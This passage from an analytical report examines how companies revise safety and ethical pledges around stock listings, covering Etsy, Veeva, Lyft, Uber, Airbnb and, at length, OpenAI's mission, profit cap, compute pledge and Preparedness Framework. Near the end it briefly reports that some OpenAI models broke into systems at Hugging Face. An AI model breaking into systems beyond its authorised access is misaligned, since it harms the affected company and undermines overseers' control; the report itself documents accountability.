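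The word "untested" was accurate, since no listed company had yet made the change. His claim about flexibility is more doubtful. Leo Strine, then chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, had argued that only the public benefit form lets directors treat the interests of workers or communities as ends in themselves. Before the listing, Posner had asked how Etsy's directors would respond if investors demanded something that helped shareholders and hurt everyone else. Without the public benefit form, the directors had less legal protection if they refused such a demand.

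Silverman offered Etsy's own goals in place of the certificate. The company would build them into its annual plans and staff performance targets, including his own, report on them to a board committee and publish its progress. These goals may have been more relevant to Etsy's business than B Lab's general standards. But Etsy could now change the goals and how it measured them, and no outside body could withdraw a certificate if it fell short.

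### Companies that adopted the legal form

Veeva Systems, which sells cloud software to the life sciences industry, became a public benefit corporation after listing, a step Etsy had called untested. It listed in 2013 as an ordinary corporation and asked its shareholders to approve the conversion in January 2021. Veeva (2021) announced that 99% of voting shareholders were in favour, including most of its largest ones. The change took effect on 1 February, and Veeva described itself as the first publicly traded company to make it.

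Veeva's shareholders accepted the form almost unanimously, which suggests that public investors don't always reject a legal duty to consider other interests. ABC News reports that shareholders generally dislike the form because it gives more power to the board. Etsy never asked its shareholders to vote on it, so we don't know whether they would have accepted it.

In 2020, before Veeva held its vote, Delaware amended its statute so that a simple majority was normally enough and directors had more protection. Cooley PubCo (2021) observes that Veeva won by enough to have passed under the old rules as well. It also notes that Veeva had two classes of shares. Holders of shares with extra votes can make such a result more likely, but their votes do not explain why large outside investors also supported it.

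Veeva also put the change to its shareholders in very different circumstances from those Etsy would have faced. Veeva's management proposed the change itself, with no certifier's deadline and no public campaign for a sale. Etsy's deadline arrived in a year when it reported a first-quarter loss, replaced its chief executive and cut more than a fifth of its staff. Its social commitments may not have caused those troubles. An article from the University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2016) attributed an earlier fall in Etsy's shares mostly to doubts about its business model. But a company in that position is still less able to ask investors for patience.

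Veeva was also asking shareholders to approve a smaller change than it might appear. *Veeva Systems converts to a public benefit corporation* (Outsourcing-Pharma, 2021) reports that the company's daily operations would stay much the same. Investors may have approved so readily because they expected the new duty to cost them little. The vote is good evidence that a listed company can adopt the form, but much weaker evidence that its shareholders would support a pledge that reduced profits.

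The insurer Lemonade and the eyewear seller Warby Parker avoided Etsy's difficulty by adopting the form before they listed, in 2020 and 2021. Anyone who bought their shares on the market knew about the directors' wider duties, and the companies did not have to win over existing public shareholders. The crowdfunding company Kickstarter went further and said it would never go public, according to Technical.ly (2017).

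Veeva, Lemonade and Warby Parker remained public benefit corporations, but each could drop a particular promise without changing its charter. Etsy's certificate was easier to lose, but it came with an outside assessor and a published score, neither of which a public benefit charter requires.

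## Uber, Lyft and Airbnb: safety claims in a prospectus and what courts made of them

In Etsy's 2015 prospectus, the chief executive praised the company's certification, while the risk factors included the possibility that Etsy might give it up. US securities law largely explains why companies pair praise with such warnings. IPO investors can sue a company over a false statement in its registration statement, even if nobody meant to deceive them. Investors sued the ride-hailing companies Lyft and Uber, which both listed in spring 2019, on these grounds over what they had written and left out about passenger safety. Lyft settled for $25 million and Uber for $200 million.

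### Liability without intent

The main rule is Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the registration statement, including the prospectus. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, a buyer can sue if any part of the document "contained an untrue statement of a material fact" when it took effect, or if the company left out a material fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

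The buyer can sue the company, its directors, everyone who signed the document and the banks that underwrote the sale. All of them except the company can escape liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document's contents. The company has no such defence and can be liable even for an honest mistake, which lawyers call strict liability.

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the general rule against securities fraud, also covers statements outside the prospectus, such as blog posts and interviews. It is harder for investors to use because they have to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A company that copies a safety claim from its blog into its prospectus therefore makes it much easier for investors to sue over that claim.

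Damages under Section 11 depend on the share price. Someone who bought Uber shares at the offering price of $45 and sold them at $30 before suing could claim at most $15 a share, less any part of the fall that Uber could prove had other causes. Investors must sue within a year of when they discovered the problem, or when a careful person would have, and no later than three years after the offering. Because Section 11 compensates only investors' losses on shares, an injured passenger can't recover anything under it, and a company owes no damages for a false safety claim that never affects the share price.

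Under Section 11, courts also judge a statement as of the day the registration takes effect. If a company sincerely promises in its prospectus to keep a safety rule and drops it a year later, that does not make the prospectus false. Investors would have to show that the promise was already untrue or misleading when the registration took effect, for example because managers had secretly decided to abandon the rule. A company can therefore be liable under Section 11 for misdescribing its pledges when it lists, but the section doesn't require it to keep them.

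### Why promises about the future are risky in an IPO

Many safety pledges are about what a company will do in the future, and Congress gave listed companies some protection for such statements in 1995. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* defines them to include "the plans and objectives of management for future operations", which would cover many pledges. A company can defeat a private suit if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could turn out differently. It can also win if the investor fails to prove that the executive who made or approved the statement actually knew it was false.

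A company holding its IPO gets neither defence. The protection applies only to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it excludes statements "made in connection with an initial public offering". The SEC can extend it by rule. The U.S. Senate committee behind the 1995 bill wrote in *Senate Report 104-98* that it meant to protect only "certain established issuers". A likely reason is that investors have little history against which to check a newcomer's forecasts.

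J. Carter Beese Jr., a former SEC commissioner, had told the same committee that lawyers went through company filings to make them "as milquetoast as possible". Beese wanted Congress to restrict investor suits, so he had reason to emphasise the problem. But his account of the incentive to write blandly is plausible, and Congress left that incentive in place for IPOs.

Newly listing companies can still use the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, an older defence that judges developed. A court can dismiss a claim about a forecast if the company accompanied the forecast with sufficiently clear warnings, which gives lawyers a reason to write long risk factors. The doctrine does not protect a company that warns something might happen when it already has.

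### Facts, opinions and puffery

Investors cannot sue over puffery, meaning statements too vague or aspirational for a reasonable investor to rely on. In the Uber case, Judge Richard Seeborg of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California distinguished "vague, generalized assertions of corporate optimism" from statements "capable of objective verification", which investors can sue over (*Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*, 2020). Investors probably could not sue a taxi company for writing "We are passionate about safety", but they could sue over "We check every driver's criminal record each year", because an outsider could check that claim against the records.

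Cheerful language about part of a business may also mislead investors, even if it contains no figure or date, when managers know that part is performing badly. Companies therefore find it hard to predict how a court will treat a sentence such as "we are committed to safety".

Adding "we believe" to a claim gives the company only partial legal protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an opinion if the company made it misleading by leaving out facts about its basis. Investors have to identify those facts, which is difficult before they have seen any internal documents.

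### The suit against Lyft

Lyft began trading on 29 March 2019 and raised $2.34 billion at $72 a share. In its prospectus, it said it had worked on safety since its first day. Investors sued in May 2019, alleging that Lyft had concealed reports of sexual assaults by its drivers. They also complained about defects in its shared bicycles. The share price fell below $72 within two weeks of the listing and had not recovered when the case settled more than three years later, according to Insurance Journal's *Lyft Reaches $25 Million Settlement of Claims it Hid Safety Problems* (2022).

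Judge Haywood Gilliam ruled on 8 September 2020 that investors could sue Lyft over some of its statements and omissions about rider safety. He dismissed the rest of their claims, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *Northern District of California Grants in Part and Denies*. Lyft did not publish its first safety report until October 2021, two and a half years after listing. In it, the company counted 4,158 reports of sexual assault from 2017 to 2019.

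The two sides told the court in February 2022 that they had agreed to settle in principle, according to the *Stipulation of Settlement* (2024) from a related case. Lyft denied wrongdoing. Bloomberg Law's *Lyft Investors Win Approval of $25 Million IPO Disclosure Deal* (2023) reports that Judge Gilliam gave final approval on 7 August 2023 and called the recovery "significant", although some investors thought it too low. The $25 million settlement was about 1% of what Lyft had raised.

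### The suit against Uber

Uber listed on 10 May 2019, selling 180 million shares at $45 each and raising nearly $8 billion. By 14 November the price had fallen to $25.99. A pension fund, the Boston Retirement System, led a suit alleging that Uber had misled investors about its finances, the legality of its business and passenger safety.

In the risk factors of its prospectus, Uber disclosed "numerous incidents and allegations worldwide" of sexual assault, abuse and kidnapping, and said it planned to publish a report on them later in 2019. But it gave no details of the incidents. Elsewhere it wrote that it was "committed to enhancing safety". In an opening letter, its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, acknowledged past missteps and told investors, "we've changed."

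Uber published the safety report in December 2019, seven months after listing. For 2017 and 2018, the report recorded nearly 6,000 sexual assaults in the United States, 19 fatal physical assaults and 107 deaths in crashes, according to the law firm Goodwin. Uber compared these figures with about 2.3 billion US trips over the two years, so the risk on any one trip was very small. The investors complained that Uber was compiling this information during the IPO while describing its progress on safety in reassuring terms.

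On 7 August 2020, Seeborg refused Uber's request to dismiss the suit. He agreed that "committed to enhancing safety" was vague on its own, but Uber had used the phrase in a document where it also admitted to a troubled past and announced "a new day", which implied that something had changed. The investors alleged that Uber still forbade its customer service staff to involve the police when passengers reported harassment or assault. If that was true, the phrase could have misled a reasonable investor.

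Seeborg also rejected Uber's other defences at that stage:

* **The warnings in the risk factors.** They were detailed, but Uber had presented as possibilities some problems that, by the investors' account, already existed.
* **Press coverage.** Uber submitted 26 news articles to argue that the market already knew about its troubles. Seeborg replied that investors do not generally have to look outside a document to find out whether it is true. Before an IPO, there is also no public share price that could already reflect bad news.
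* **Opinion.** Uber argued that some statements were only its beliefs. The investors had pointed to facts Uber allegedly knew, including the contents of the coming safety report, that contradicted those beliefs.

Seeborg had to assume the investors' allegations were true when he made this ruling. He decided which statements they could sue over, not whether Uber had lied. The two sides then exchanged evidence for years. *Boston Retirement System v. Uber Technologies, Inc*, by the investors' law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow, lists almost 894,000 pages from Uber and its executives and 46 depositions. In April 2024 both sides accepted a mediator's proposal of $200 million, and Seeborg later approved it. The case never went to trial, so it did not establish what Uber's managers believed about safety when they wrote the prospectus.

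The settlement was about 2.5% of what Uber had raised. It also covered the claims about Uber's finances and legality, so nobody can say how much of it was for safety. A settlement may reflect the cost and risk of a trial as well as the strength of the claims, so neither sum is a good measure of how misleading the safety statements were.

Both suits were class actions, in which a few investors sue on behalf of everyone who bought the shares. An investor with a small loss has little reason to pay for years of litigation alone. SpaceX, the rocket company that listed in 2026, adopted terms that bar shareholders from suing as a class and send some disputes to private arbitration, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* explains that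 claims about the IPO itself stay in a Texas business court. If courts uphold such terms and other companies copy them, a false safety claim in a prospectus will cost companies less, and lawyers will have less reason to soften the wording.

### A mining company's safety record and a computer maker's ethics code

Courts have also ruled on broad ethical and safety statements by companies that had been listed for years. Investors brought the two cases below under the fraud rule, which requires them to prove intent, but judges apply much the same puffery test.

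In April 2010 an explosion at the US coal producer Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had repeatedly told investors that safety was its top priority, and had published injury rates that compared well with the industry's. Shareholders sued, alleging that the company had put production first and had accumulated serious safety violations. Massey argued that its general statements were puffery, but in March 2012 a federal judge in West Virginia disagreed and let the case go ahead. Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey in 2011, later settled the case for $265 million.

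Hewlett-Packard, the computer maker, won its case. It had strengthened and publicised its code of business conduct after a 2006 scandal in which its investigators obtained people's phone records by deception. In August 2010 its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after an inquiry into his relationship with a contractor found that he had broken the code. Shareholders argued that by promoting the code, Hewlett-Packard had implied that its executives followed it. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in January 2017 and called such codes "inherently aspirational". It noted that the SEC expects companies to publish an ethics code. If publishing one amounted to a guarantee, any breach by an executive could become securities fraud.

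Much of the difference comes from what the statements were about. Massey described its own safety performance to investors, in a business where accidents can close a mine, while Hewlett-Packard set out how its staff should behave. By this reasoning, Google's "Don't be evil" would be very hard to sue over, but its 2004 statement that it did not accept payment for search results was a factual claim that investors could test.

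These rulings give companies that want to avoid lawsuits a reason to be specific about risks and vague about promises. The more precisely a company describes its safety practices, the easier it is for outsiders to check them and for investors to sue. But outsiders need specific promises to judge whether the company will keep them.

### Airbnb's deadline

Airbnb, the home rental company, publicly set a deadline for safety checks that fell five days after its stock market listing. On 6 November 2019, about a week after a shooting at a party in a rented house in California killed five people, chief executive Brian Chesky announced a set of safety measures. Airbnb would start verifying all seven million of its listings, checking that the photos, address and details were accurate and that the home met standards of cleanliness and safety. It would review every home and host by 15 December 2020,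 aiming to verify all of them.

Most of Airbnb's pledge was specific enough to count as a commitment, with a date, a number and a list of things to check. It was also looser than many headlines suggested. Airbnb promised to review every listing by the deadline but only aimed to verify them all, so it could have kept its promise with many listings still unverified.

Airbnb published its registration statement in November 2020 and began trading on 10 December. In the risk factors, it told investors that it had not independently verified the safety, suitability, location and quality of all its hosts' listings, and might not do so in future.

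| Date | What Airbnb said or did |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | Promised to review every home and host by 15 December 2020, aiming to verify all of them |
| May 2020 | Cut about 1,900 jobs, a quarter of its staff, as the pandemic stopped travel |
| November 2020 | Warned investors that it had not verified all listings and might not |
| 10 December 2020 | Began trading, five days before the deadline |
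| September 2023 | Announced that it would verify all listings in its five largest markets by the end of that year |

Airbnb's 2023 promise to verify homes in five countries implies that it had not already verified every home in the world. The new programme also checked less than the original review, focusing on whether a home existed at the stated address and whether the host had access to it. It is unclear how far the original review had progressed by its deadline.

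The pandemic is at least as good an explanation for Airbnb's missed goal as a decision to weaken the pledge before listing. Airbnb lost most of its bookings for a time in 2020 and could not easily inspect homes during lockdowns. Its lawyers also had good reason to include the warning in the prospectus, whatever the company's plans. If Airbnb had repeated the 2019 pledge to investors without qualification when managers knew the work was behind schedule, it would have invited the kind of suit Uber was then facing.

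The phrase "might not" in Airbnb's warning is standard legal caution and weak evidence of its intentions. But when a company writes, as Airbnb also did, that it has not done something in the past, it is reporting a fact and would be liable if the statement were false. Such admissions are therefore more useful than warnings about the future for checking whether a company kept a pledge.

### One sentence in three drafts

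The invented drone maker from earlier had pledged to ground every model that failed an independent crash test. Suppose its lawyers rewrite the pledge twice before it goes into the prospectus.

| Draft | Wording | What an investor would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Firm promise | "We will ground every model that fails an independent crash test." | The company was already flying a failed model, or had decided that it would. |
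| Goal | "We aim to ground models that fail an independent crash test." | The company had no such aim, or left out facts that made the statement misleading. |
| Risk factor | "We may not ground every model that fails an independent crash test, and an accident could harm our business." | The company was already flying failed models, so "may" hid a known fact. |

Suppose the company has forty models and has grounded all those that failed except one, which a single depot is still flying by mistake. Under the first draft, investors have a strong argument that the statement was misleading, and it is no defence for the company to prove that head office didn't know. The investors would still have to show that the fact was material, and they could not recover for any part of a fall in the share price that the company proved had other causes.

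The same mistake does much less damage under the second draft. The company did aim to ground failed models, and one oversight does not disprove that. Its lawyers can also argue that "aim" is too vague for anyone to rely on. The investors would need stronger evidence, such as a budget in which the company assumed failed models would keep flying.

The third draft leaves investors little to sue over. They could argue, as Uber's investors did, that the company presented an existing problem as a possibility. The lawyers can head off that argument by adding a few words: "We have not always grounded, and may not in future ground, every model that fails." The company would then have disclosed the mistake in general terms without promising anything.

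The depot flies the same drone under the same safety policy in all three versions. The lawyers have only reduced the risk of a lawsuit. A prospectus with softer safety language than an earlier blog post is therefore weak evidence that a company has become less careful, and the same caution applies to reading the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus.

Legal caution is a weaker explanation when a company also rewrites the policy its staff follow. Section 11 requires an accurate prospectus, and the drone maker could have complied by accurately describing its strict policy and admitting the lapse. Lawyers may still recommend changing the policy before a listing, because investors cannot accuse a company of misdescribing a firm promise it no longer makes.

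## OpenAI: mission, profit cap and safety framework from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had not listed at the start of December 2026, although it sent the SEC a draft registration statement in June. By then it had revised or given up several of its best-known pledges while raising money from private investors. The terms of private rounds usually stay secret, but some of OpenAI's became public. In one round, investors made their funding conditional on a change in its legal structure.

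| Date | Pledge or revision | Financing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Starts as a non-profit with no need to earn a financial return | Donors pledge $1 billion |
| April 2018 | Promises in a charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is closer to the goal | |
| March 2019 | Creates a for-profit arm and caps the first investors' returns at 100 times their money | Microsoft invests $1 billion in July |
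| July 2023 | Promises a safety team 20% of the computing power it has secured | Microsoft had announced a further large investment in January |
| January 2024 | Removes its ban on military uses | |
| October 2024 | | Raises $6.6 billion, which becomes debt unless OpenAI restructures |
| April 2025 | Adds a clause that lets it adjust safeguards if a rival is careless | Had reached a valuation of $300 billion in March |
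| October 2025 | Abolishes the profit cap and accepts safety conditions from two attorneys general | SoftBank completes a $41 billion investment in December |
| November 2025 | Tax filing for 2024 becomes public, without the word "safely" | |
| April 2026 | Leaves the promise to stop competing out of its new principles | Had been in talks in February for up to $90 billion |
| June 2026 | | Submits a draft registration statement |
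| August and September 2026 | Pauses some training and promises a new safety framework | Rules out an IPO in 2026 |
| December 2026 | | Seeks up to $20 billion, with an IPO expected in the first half of 2027 |

OpenAI has raised money so often since 2023 that almost any revision would fall within a few months of a financing. Two events being close together in the table is therefore weak evidence that one caused the other.

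### The founding statement and the founders' private notes

In its founding announcement of December 2015, OpenAI described itself as a non-profit research company. Its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would encourage its researchers to publish their work and share any patents with the world.

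In private, the founders were less firm about openness. Their messages became public mainly through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave OpenAI about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In January 2016, weeks after the announcement, the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the technology, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk agreed.

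By 2017 the founders thought they would need far more money than donors would give, and they discussed forming a for-profit company. Musk wanted control of it, the others refused, and the talks collapsed. Sam Altman, now the chief executive, told Musk that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit. But Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in his private notes that he did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit, because that would have been a lie if they turned it into a for-profit three months later.

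Musk's lawyers treated the notes as proof that the founders had deceived him. OpenAI replied that he had quoted them selectively and had himself wanted a for-profit company, which the emails confirm. The notes record one founder's thoughts during a tense negotiation, and OpenAI did not create a for-profit arm until 2019. Still, the notes are unusually direct evidence that a founder privately doubted the non-profit structure would last while OpenAI was still publicly describing itself as free of any need for financial return.

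Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the charity he had funded. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding. OpenAI won because of the time limit, so the verdict did not settle whether it had broken a promise.

### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018, OpenAI published a charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even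 chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI promised to help a competitor win, which few companies have ever done. The pledge was fairly specific, since it had a trigger and a required action. Its weak point was that OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival shared its values, was careful enough and was close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI). A company in a race has reason to answer no to all three. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, summarizes the pledge as applying only "under specific conditions".

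On 26 April 2026, Altman set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Euronews (2026) compared them with the charter and found that the principles did not mention stepping aside for another project. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had become "a much larger force in the world" and promised to be open about when and how its principles changed. In its policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guided its work.

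OpenAI did not announce withdrawing the 2018 promise, so this looks more like a silent lapse than a deletion. It is hard to tell whether the promise still applies. If it does, it is relevant now because Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest rivals, presents itself as a safety-conscious developer.

A related safeguard appears to have ended the next day, 27 April 2026 (Willison, 2026). Under a clause in their agreement, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so OpenAI could withhold AGI from it. Willison traced the clause back to Microsoft's 2019 investment.

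### The profit cap and how investors ended it

When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, the non-profit kept control and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors. Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could receive up to $1 billion, and the non-profit would get anything above that.

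The cap was definite and outsiders could understand it, but it was so high that it would take effect only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. OpenAI later loosened it. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, the $1 billion limit in the example would double in about four years and pass $6 billion after ten.

Investors then asked OpenAI to remove the profit cap. According to Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company became a more conventional for-profit, in which investors could own shares with no cap on profits. Because the investors wrote this demand into the deal, the link between financing and revision does not have to be inferred from dates. But the demand concerned who would receive the profits, and the reported terms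 did not mention testing or safeguards.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a structure in which the non-profit would hold shares but give up control of the business. It retreated in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. It said the non-profit would stay in control, but it still planned to replace the capped returns with ordinary shares.

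The two attorneys general accepted a final version in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, with no limit on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft held 27%, and staff and other investors owned the rest.

The charity gave up its claim to all profits above the cap, which might have been worth an enormous sum or nothing, in exchange for shares that already had a high price. Ebrahim thinks regulators could have demanded more for the charity. When the California health insurer Health Net became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a charitable foundation.

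### The attorneys general's conditions

An attorney general can go to court to protect a charity's assets, so OpenAI needed both officials to accept its plan. They used that power to obtain conditions on safety:

* The Foundation appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group.
* On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
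* The Foundation's safety and security committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it.
* The chair of that committee may not be a director of OpenAI Group but can attend its board meetings and see its papers.
* Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must not serve on the company's board.
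* OpenAI must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

On paper, these conditions bind OpenAI more tightly on safety than the public benefit form alone would, although the same restructuring removed a limit on profit. OpenAI's directors must leave profit out of safety decisions, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation may weigh the two against each other. OpenAI also cannot withdraw the conditions as easily as a policy on its website, because it accepted them in agreements with public officials.

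California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, predicted that "safety will be prioritized". Ebrahim doubts this for two reasons. Neither the Foundation nor the company mentions safety in its mission, so it will be hard to hold directors accountable for it. And when he wrote, in early 2026, all but one of the directors sat on both boards, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The second objection is more serious, and the condition requiring two separate directors only partly addresses it, because the others can still serve on both boards.

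Ebrahim also argues that the Foundation gave up nearly three-quarters of its control because it owns only 26% of the shares. That confuses ownership with control. A shareholder that appoints every director can control a company even if its stake is small. Google's founders, for example, kept control through shares that carried ten votes each. The more likely problem is that the Foundation will be reluctant to use its control, because the value of its endowment depends on the company it supervises.

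### When "safely" appeared in the tax filings

US charities describe their mission in a yearly tax return, Form 990, which the tax authority makes public and can use to judge whether they still qualify for tax exemption. OpenAI's return for 2024 came out in November 2025, a few weeks after the restructuring, and Ebrahim noticed that OpenAI had removed "safely" from its mission statement.

Press accounts differ on how long the word had been there. According to the forms, it was not in every earlier filing, although Gioino (2026) wrote in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that it was. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, extracted the wording for every year from 2016 to 2024.

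| Years covered | What changed | Words about safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | Original text | "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| 2018 and 2019 | Drops the aim of openly sharing plans and capabilities | Same |
| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" | Same |
| 2021 | Aims to build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" itself | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
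| 2022 and 2023 | Adds one significant word | "safely benefits humanity", and the 2021 phrase |
| 2024 | Replaces the whole text with one sentence | None |

OpenAI added "safely" in its filing for 2022, kept it in the one for 2023 and removed it from the one for 2024. The confusion probably comes from the phrase "safe AI technology", which OpenAI used in various forms from 2016 to 2023. Gioino's headline also refers to six changes, but she reproduces six versions, which makes five changes.

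OpenAI's reworded mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Ebrahim reads the change as a signal that the company now puts profit ahead of safety. Gioino quotes OpenAI as saying that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". OpenAI said it still planned to pursue that goal mainly by trying to build safe AGI.

OpenAI's reply has some merit. It had already used the sentence in its 2018 charter, and the language had been on its website for years before it appeared on the tax form. "Safely" was also too vague to count as a commitment.

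The same edit removed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had drawn less attention. OpenAI had kept the phrase in its filings for five years after it set up a business to earn returns for investors. Anyone who relied only on the forms would have dated the shift to seeking returns to 2024 instead of 2019.

### Computing power for safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to use over the next four years. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led the team.

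The promise was less precise than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 1,000 a year later. The promise would cover 20 units, or 2% of the later total. The wording also did not make clear how much the team should have in any one year. OpenAI did not publish its computing budget, so outsiders could not check whether it kept the promise.

Ten months later Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman publicly agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The same month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned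 down its requests.

Those people may have had grievances, and OpenAI could argue that the four years had not run out. But the company published no figures to rebut them, and it is hard to see how the disbanded team could have used the rest of its share. OpenAI never rewrote this promise, and outsiders learned only from staff that it had probably not been kept. Ebrahim cites a report in the newsletter Platformer that OpenAI later disbanded its "mission alignment" team as well.

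### Military uses

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned customers from using its models for "weapons development" and for "military and warfare". On 10 January, OpenAI rewrote the policies. It kept a rule against using its services to harm people, with developing or using weapons as an example, but dropped the broader ban on military work. Sam Biddle reported the deletion in The Intercept two days later.

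OpenAI said it had wanted rules that were easier to remember and apply. It added that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency. Simplifying the rules did not require removing the military ban, which was only two words long. The second reason does explain the removal, since OpenAI wanted to do work that the old text appeared to forbid.

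This narrowed the scope of OpenAI's commitment, but less than Google's change did a year later, because OpenAI kept a rule about weapons. OpenAI's later defense work was much larger than the example it had given. In June 2025 the Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million, and in February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said the terms ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons.

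### The Preparedness Framework and its clause about rivals

OpenAI first published its safety framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company tests its models for three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

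Each ability has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI may not release it without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, and must "halt further development" until it has specified them. An internal group assesses the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

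OpenAI added an escape clause in the 2025 version. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that ability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must then meet three conditions:

1. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
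3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is that one company's restraint achieves little if others go ahead. Google made a similar argument for dropping its weapons pledge, as did Anthropic for dropping its pause commitment. OpenAI's clause is more limited than either revision because it leaves the rule in place until a specific event occurs and requires the company to announce any change.

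But the third condition sets a low minimum. If a rival has no safeguards, almost anything OpenAI does will be more protective. The constraint therefore has to come mostly from the first condition, and OpenAI alone decides whether it has met that condition.

In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that models could manipulate people's beliefs. It said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and could be handled by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and by investigating misuse. It also moved nuclear risks to a list of topics for further research. The revision softened the framework overall, mainly because of the escape clause, but it also made AI self-improvement a separate category and set five published criteria for which risks OpenAI tracks.

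### The framework under pressure in 2026

OpenAI's framework was tested in August 2026, two months after the company submitted its draft registration statement. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a coming model called Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development. Separately, other OpenAI models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI wrote that Astra was not involved.

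OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. New monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models were using.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed the framework exactly. It was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It halted much of the work on Astra but let some training continue under the new controls. That complied with the framework if the controls were adequate for a Critical model, a standard OpenAI set itself. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But it was still relying on the 2025 text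 when it classed Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. By 10 September, 34 days after the first warning, it was selling an Astra-based product for banks.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would replace or extend the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any large reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It calls full "safety cases", the detailed arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use, an "aspirational north star", and says that OpenAI is working on a framework to codify the new practices. The April 2025 version still appears to be the latest one in force, so it is too early to say whether the rewrite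 will strengthen or soften OpenAI's commitments.

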